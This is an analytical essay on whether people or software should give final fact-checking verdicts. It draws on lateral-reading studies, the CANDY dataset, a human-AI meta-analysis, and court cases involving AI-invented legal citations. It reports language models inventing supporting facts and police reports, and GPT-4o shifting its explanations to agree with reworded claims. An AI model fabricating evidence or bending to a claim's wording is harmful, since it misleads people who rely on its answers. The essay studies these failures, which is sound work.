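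In one task, participants compared two articles on bullying, with up to five minutes for each. One came from the American Academy of Pediatrics, which has 64,000 members and is the largest professional organisation of its kind. The other came from the American College of Pediatricians, which has perhaps 200 to 500 members and split from the Academy in 2002 over adoption by same-sex couples. In its article, the College advises schools against anti-bullying programmes that focus on particular groups. In another task, participants looked at minimumwage.com, which argues that higher wages lead to job losses. They had five minutes, then up to three more with a hint to look for the sponsor. A public relations firm that lobbies for restaurants and hotels runs the site through a research institute it created.

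| | Fact-checkers | Historians | Students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score on the College, out of 2 | 2.0 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Average score on the Academy, out of 2 | 2.0 | 1.2 | 0.4 |
| Seconds before leaving the College's first page, for those who left | 32 | 88 | 100 |
| Average score on minimumwage.com before the hint, out of 4 | 3.3 | 1.3 | 0.5 |
| Found the public relations firm, with or without the hint | 100% | 60% | 40% |

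Most historians and students judged the College by its own page. Seven of the ten historians commented on the references at the end of the article, and several said these made them trust the article more. The fact-checkers quickly opened new browser tabs to see what other people had written about the College. Wineburg and McGrew call this lateral reading. One fact-checker spent eight seconds on the page before searching for the College's name, and correctly assessed both the article and the College in under two minutes.

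Some historians also lacked basic search skills. One tried to investigate minimumwage.com but typed its name as separate words, without quotation marks or a term such as "funding". All the results came from the organisation she was investigating, so she went back to reading its website.

The study is small, and both tasks involved an organisation whose name hides its purpose, which favoured anyone in the habit of looking up sponsors. Most of the fact-checkers worked in New York or Washington and may already have had more subject knowledge about political front groups. The historians were also working outside their field. Subject knowledge might matter more for spotting errors in a page's content. Wineburg and McGrew cite an earlier study in which people who knew more about cars were better at detecting errors in Wikipedia. Still, their own results are good evidence that a doctorate and a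 career spent evaluating documents don't automatically make someone good at checking websites. Two of the historians read much as the fact-checkers did, so this way of reading isn't limited to one profession.

### The case for a human final judgement

A person can contact witnesses. One fact-checker rejected the institute behind minimumwage.com partly because a *New York Times* reporter had gone to its address and seen no sign that it had an office there. A search tool could have found that report, but the reporter had to visit the address first.

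*CANDY* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a collection of about 20,000 true and false news claims in Chinese, includes a similar example. One claim was that a butcher in Jilin Province had killed 12 people over a land dispute. A language model confirmed it and mentioned a police report, but the police investigated and found that no such case had occurred. Before their investigation, a checker could at best have left the claim unsettled. These examples show that people are needed to produce evidence, but not that a person must also give the verdict, because software can read the reporter's account or the police statement afterwards.

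People may also be better at taking context into account. A local journalist might know that a rumour has circulated for years, or that a politician's phrase means something different to supporters. A claim's wording can influence language models too easily. Guo and colleagues took 200 claims for which GPT-4o had invented supporting facts and rewrote each to say that the event had not happened. GPT-4o still invented facts in 93% of its responses, and 57% of its explanations changed to agree with the new wording. When the researchers turned the claims into questions, only 14% of responses contained invented facts. Developers can use software to turn claims into questions, which partly fixes the weakness without a person.

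Weighing sources is harder to reduce to a rule. In *Improving Human Evaluation of Factual Accuracy in Language Models*, Soren Dunn, a student researcher, drew on guides for fact-checkers and librarians to write step-by-step procedures for people who check a model's claims. Dunn then looked for false claims that would pass. The strictest procedure required several reputable sources from the model and another found by the checker. The claim that scientists have conclusively shown the existence of precognition, the supposed ability to know the future, still passed. Its sources included an encyclopedia entry, a news article and books by academics.

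Dunn chose this example to defeat the procedure, and counted a source as supporting the claim whenever someone could reasonably read it that way. The example is therefore weak evidence of how often such a procedure fails. But the problem is real, because counting reputable sources doesn't supply the knowledge needed to judge the claim. Someone with a background in psychology would know that the published results are small and disputed, and that a claim contradicting so much of physics needs unusually strong evidence.

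The remaining argument for human judgement is accountability. A doctor, lawyer or editor can be asked to explain a decision and can lose a job or licence over it. Software can't be held accountable in this way, although the company that sells it can be sued.

### Four levels of education with GPT-4o

Guo and colleagues also tested how much people add to a language model's verdicts. They recruited 48 people, 12 at each of four levels of education, to judge 140 claims. Half the claims dated from before GPT-4o's training data ended in late 2023 and half from after. At each level, three people worked alone, three used the Chinese search engine Baidu, three used GPT-4o, and three used GPT-4o with web search. Each cell below shows the percentage of correct judgements on the earlier claims, then on the later ones.

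| Help | Elementary school | Middle school | Undergraduate | Master's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.3 / 61.7 | 65.7 / 66.3 | 71.7 / 72.3 | 73.0 / 72.7 |
| Baidu | 68.7 / 72.3 | 76.3 / 76.0 | 82.3 / 79.7 | 85.7 / 82.0 |
| GPT-4o | 79.3 / 74.3 | 82.0 / 77.7 | 84.7 / 78.7 | 85.0 / 82.7 |
| GPT-4o with web search | 81.0 / 76.7 | 82.7 / 79.3 | 86.7 / 85.0 | 87.7 / 86.7 |

GPT-4o alone was right on 78% of the earlier claims and 71% of the later ones. With its help but no web search, elementary-level participants beat those scores by only 1.3 and 3.3 points, while master's students beat them by 7.0 and 11.7 points. This fits the view that education helps people recognise when a model is wrong. Education also made more difference where GPT-4o was less accurate. The gap between these two groups, the highest and lowest education levels, was 5.7 points on the earlier claims and 8.4 on the later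 ones.

Each cell has only three people, so these results are suggestive at best. The paper states that GPT-4o helped more than web search in every group, but in its table, master's students did better with Baidu on the earlier claims, and undergraduates did better with it on the later ones. Each difference is a point or less, which one person could have caused by judging about two more of the 70 claims correctly. The results don't establish which kind of help is better for these groups.

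The participants with less education were presumably also younger, since Guo and colleagues describe the groups as school and university students. The researchers didn't select any group for subject knowledge or verification skill. The claims came from public Chinese websites, many of which exist to correct rumours, so participants who searched may have found the published answer. Most importantly, the researchers didn't report how GPT-4o with web search scored without a person. Master's students with that tool scored 87.7% on the earlier claims, but the tool might have scored nearly as well by itself.

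### When a person makes the verdict worse

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) provides the broadest evidence against a human final judgement. It combines the results of 106 experiments, published between 2020 and mid-2023, that tested people alone, an AI system alone, and the two together. To compare different tasks, it uses Hedges' *g*, which is roughly the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores.

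| Comparison | *g* |
|---|---|
| People with AI, compared with people alone | +0.64 |
| People with AI, compared with the better of the two alone | −0.23 |
| The same, in experiments where people alone beat the AI | +0.46 |
| The same, in experiments where the AI alone beat people | −0.54 |

AI assistance usually helped people, but on average people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate the pattern with an earlier study that used the same design for several tasks. The AI recognised fake hotel reviews with 73% accuracy, compared with 55% for people alone and 69% for people with the AI. The AI was also 73% accurate at classifying pictures of birds, but people scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI.

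A simple calculation helps to explain this. Suppose the software's verdict is right on a share *a* of claims, and a person corrects a share *h* of its wrong verdicts and spoils a share *d* of its right ones. The person improves on the software only if the corrections outnumber the spoiled verdicts, which means that

*h* / *d* > *a* / (1 − *a*).

In the bird task, people must have corrected at least 63% of the AI's errors. In the hotel review task, they must have changed at least 5% of its right answers to wrong ones. The people who read ChatGPT's explanations in Si and colleagues' experiment had a ratio of 2.7, but needed 3.5 to improve on its verdicts.

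As the software improves, a reviewer must wrongly change far fewer of its right verdicts to improve the results. Suppose a reviewer corrects 80% of the software's wrong verdicts. If the software is right 73% of the time, the reviewer can wrongly change up to 30% of its right verdicts before lowering overall accuracy. The limit falls to about 9% if the software is right 90% of the time, and to 0.8% if it is right 99% of the time. Few people are likely to be that careful with claims outside their own field.

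This is a strong argument against having a person approve or reject every verdict, but a weaker one against triage. If software is right on 95% of all claims but only 60% of the uncertain ones, a person who sees just the uncertain ones needs a ratio of 1.5. Vaccaro and colleagues found only three experiments that divided the parts of a task between people and AI in advance. The average effect was positive, at 0.22, but the margin of error ran from −0.42 to 0.87, so these experiments don't show whether such a division works.

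The experiments in the meta-analysis covered decisions from medicine to image classification, and their results varied greatly. The gain from combining people with AI depended on whether people were better than the AI at the task. CANDY is an exception, because GPT-4o alone beat most of the unaided participants, yet every group did better with its help than the group or the model did alone. With three people per group, this could be partly chance. The type of participant made no statistically clear difference across the experiments, and neither did explanations or displays of the AI's confidence. Participants included doctors, students and crowd workers, so calling somebody an expert isn't enough to predict a gain.

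Experts may no longer be more accurate than language models at some parts of checking. Wu and colleagues' comparison of a language model with physicians suggests this, as do the wrong human labels that Seo and colleagues found. In both cases, though, the source text came with the claim. Experts who only compare two texts can't use their ability to find a better source or call somebody. A fairer comparison would give experts and a current model the same new claims, let each gather evidence, and measure the accuracy of both.

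### Turning a fact-checker's rules into software

Verification skill may also be less exclusively human than it seems, because lateral reading consists largely of steps that can be written down, such as searching for an organisation's name and following the best source to its origin. In *Standing on the Shoulders of Giants*, Chen, He and Li (2026) gave a search agent written rules of this kind. They took two public documents from the fact-checking department of Agence France-Presse (AFP), a news agency, and had Claude Opus 4.7 rewrite the relevant parts as short instructions for tasks such as judging a source's credibility or testing whether two sources are independent. The agent chose the instructions it needed at each step.

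They tested the agent, called SkillCheck, on 491 claims from AVeriTeC, with four possible verdicts.

| Language model | Correct without AFP's rules | Correct with them |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70.8% | 74.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 69.4% | 74.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 73.9% | 76.9% |
| Qwen3.5, 35 billion parameters | 66.9% | 69.1% |

The gains are modest, and the one for Qwen could be due to chance. But with the rules, GPT-4o mini outperformed the larger GPT-4o without them, at about 40% of the larger model's cost per claim. Giving GPT-4o the rules raised its cost roughly sixfold. Using the rules only during the search produced most of the improvement in both OpenAI models. The agent also improved by 5.6 to 7 points on 199 recent claims when it searched the open web.

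AFP's original documents helped much less, raising GPT-4o's accuracy by 0.4 points and GPT-4o mini's by 1.2. Chen and colleagues suggest that the documents mix broad principles with procedures meant for people, while the rewritten version specifies what the agent should do next.

The rules didn't give the agent a fact-checker's judgement about when to apply them. One claim was that 52% of Nigerians lived in urban areas. Without the rules, the agent accepted it because published estimates were between 53% and 54%. With them, it required a statistic for the exact year and left the claim unsettled, although AVeriTeC's label was "supported". Another claim was that Amy Coney Barrett, now a US Supreme Court justice, had made a remark about stupid questions at her confirmation hearing. The agent found no primary source for the remark and labelled the claim "refuted". This matched AVeriTeC's label,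 but failing to find a quotation in a few searches doesn't prove that she never said it. The agent lacked direct confirmation in both cases but gave different verdicts.

Chen and colleagues left out AFP's editorial policies and the tasks that only human fact-checkers can do. They also didn't test any fact-checkers on the same claims, so the study shows that written expertise improves an agent, but not how close the agent comes to an expert. The best version of the agent still got almost a quarter of the claims wrong.

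### Accuracy and responsibility

One reason to keep a person in charge is that they might make verdicts more accurate, which experiments can test. Another is that somebody might need to be responsible for the result even if the software is more accurate. Evidence for one reason doesn't support the other. Vaccaro and colleagues accept that legal, ethical or safety reasons sometimes rule out full automation. In those cases, they say, it makes sense to ask whether people do better with AI than alone, and on average they did.

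Holding someone responsible for the verdicts doesn't in itself require a person to judge every claim. A publisher could answer for its automated checker's mistakes as it does for an employee's. It could appoint an editor to approve the procedure, check samples and publish corrections. A hospital that has a doctor sign hundreds of automated verdicts a day has someone to hold responsible, but it shouldn't tell patients that a doctor has checked those verdicts.

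Some professions do require personal checking. Rule 11, which governs filings in US federal courts, makes lawyers responsible for the contents of documents they sign. A New York judge wrote in a February 2026 ruling that a lawyer who submits cases without reading them violates the rule. Court records show that many people don't check carefully even when they are responsible, so accountability doesn't reliably improve accuracy.

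### Lawyers who didn't check

The best public record of such failures is Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, a database of court decisions about material that an AI system invented, usually citations. Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, had found 1,455 cases by 17 May 2026. By 10 October the total was 2,184, including 1,492 in the United States, according to Vaquill AI (2026), a company that sells legal data. The database grew by about five cases a day between those dates, though some of the additions may be older decisions.

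Vaquill AI counted 587 US entries involving lawyers. There were 4 from 2023, 14 from 2024, 207 from 2025 and 361 from 2026 up to October. Most of the other US entries involved people representing themselves. The database marks a professional sanction in 116 of the 587, and some entries record only a warning, so the total is not a count of punished lawyers, though news stories often treat it as one. The database can't show what share of lawyers skip their checks, because nobody knows how many filings were prepared with AI.

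National Law Review's *From Hallucination to Sanctions* (2026) describes one of the most serious cases, which began with a trademark dispute in New York. In June 2025, the defendant's lawyer filed a brief that cited 60 cases, 14 of which didn't exist. When the court ordered him to explain, his response also seemed to be AI-generated and contained another false citation. He then proposed a further brief that cited another invented case. Under oath, he admitted that he had relied on AI. By his own account, he had put the original brief through three rounds of AI review and had never checked the citations himself.

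Judge Failla found that he had acted in bad faith and entered a default judgment, so his client lost without a decision on the merits. In October 2026 she ordered him to pay $38,877.59 in fees and costs to the lawyer who had reported the problem. She wrote that the court "does not oppose the use of AI" in legal research and writing, but she objected to his repeated refusal to verify what he filed.

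This lawyer had the education and subject knowledge to recognise a false citation, but he didn't check the ones in his brief. Automated review also failed, leaving 14 invented cases in the brief after three rounds. An ordinary search of a legal database would probably have exposed them. Software can do that search too, which would leave the lawyer to judge whether each real case supports the argument.

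Answers from specialist tools still need human judgement. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a study by Magesh and colleagues in which legal research tools that retrieve real documents still hallucinated at rates of 17% to 33%. Vaquill AI found roughly 30 to 40 US entries that named a product sold to lawyers.

Qualified people also caught many of these errors. In the trademark case, other lawyers found the invented citations. Opponents in a lawsuit have a strong reason to look for mistakes, and they usually know the law as well as the lawyer who made them. Someone who asks a chatbot a private question has no opponent to check the answer, so people probably detect invented sources more often in court than in most other places.

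Financial penalties may be too small to change behaviour. Suppose a lawyer charges $300 an hour and needs five minutes to look up each of 60 cases (both figures are invented). Checking them all takes $1,500 of the lawyer's time. The median payment in the US lawyer entries that record one is $3,000. If that were the only consequence, checking would save money only when the chance of having to pay was above 50%. Damage to a career is probably a better deterrent. Citizen Digital's *Courts cracking down on AI-assisted legal briefs* reports that Charlotin told the news agency AFP that such a lawyer's credibility is "in tatters", even though some still win.

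Sometimes the person responsible for a document hasn't seen it. *Three Strikes and You're Out*, in the National Law Review, describes another New York case, in which a lawyer had let others use his court login to file papers he had not written, reviewed or authorised. The court could sanction him because his name was on the papers, but that didn't mean anybody had checked the contents.

### Time pressure, loss of skill and training

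People can also fail to check because they have no time. In November 2026 a Delaware judge found that three lawyers had broken professional rules over a brief with invented authorities, and fined two of them $3,000 each. *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* (Keckley, 2026) reports that the third had told the court he received the filing at the last minute, but took responsibility for its errors. His account may well be true, and a reviewer with so little time can't catch many errors.

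Time pressure affects skilled people less because they check faster. In the minimum wage task, fact-checkers took an average of 3 minutes and 25 seconds to identify the firm behind the website, while the six historians who managed it took six minutes. But even the professionals took more than three minutes to answer one question about one source, so an employer who allows thirty seconds per claim will get little benefit from hiring them.

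Relying on a checker can also erode the skill needed for the final judgement. Althea's users gained no lasting skill, but that experiment involved members of the public over a short period, so it is weak evidence about professionals who use a tool for years. Triage could make the problem worse, because new fact-checkers would have to learn on the hardest claims if software settled all the easy ones.

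An employer could reduce this risk by having staff judge some claims before they see the software's verdict. Adding a few claims with known answers would show whether the staff's accuracy was falling. Dunn similarly suggests choosing reviewers by training or testing them on difficult claims with known answers. Both methods take time away from real work, but they measure how many errors reviewers catch, which anyone making decisions about triage needs to know.

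Training should cover the fact-checkers' methods, which are fairly simple and more useful than checklists. A checklist that tells people to look for references, a named author or a .org address would have made the College's website seem reliable, because it had all three. The fact-checkers left unfamiliar pages quickly, looked through the search results before clicking on one, and traced important statements to their origin. Wineburg and McGrew only observed people, so their study doesn't show that a course in these methods would make historians as accurate as fact-checkers. With AFP's guidelines, general principles helped the software far less than specific steps did, which may be a hint for teachers, though people may learn differently.

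Training can also cover where a particular tool tends to fail. In the research that Blanchard and colleagues reviewed, this helped people detect errors. A reviewer who knows that a checker often drops qualifiers can compare those first.

A day's training can teach a fact-checker a new search method, but not the subject knowledge to tell whether a dose is safe for a child. A pharmacist, in turn, may not recognise a front group's website. Difficult claims should therefore go to different experts, with doubtful doses sent to the pharmacist and doubtful sources to the fact-checker. A claim that depends on both may need two people.
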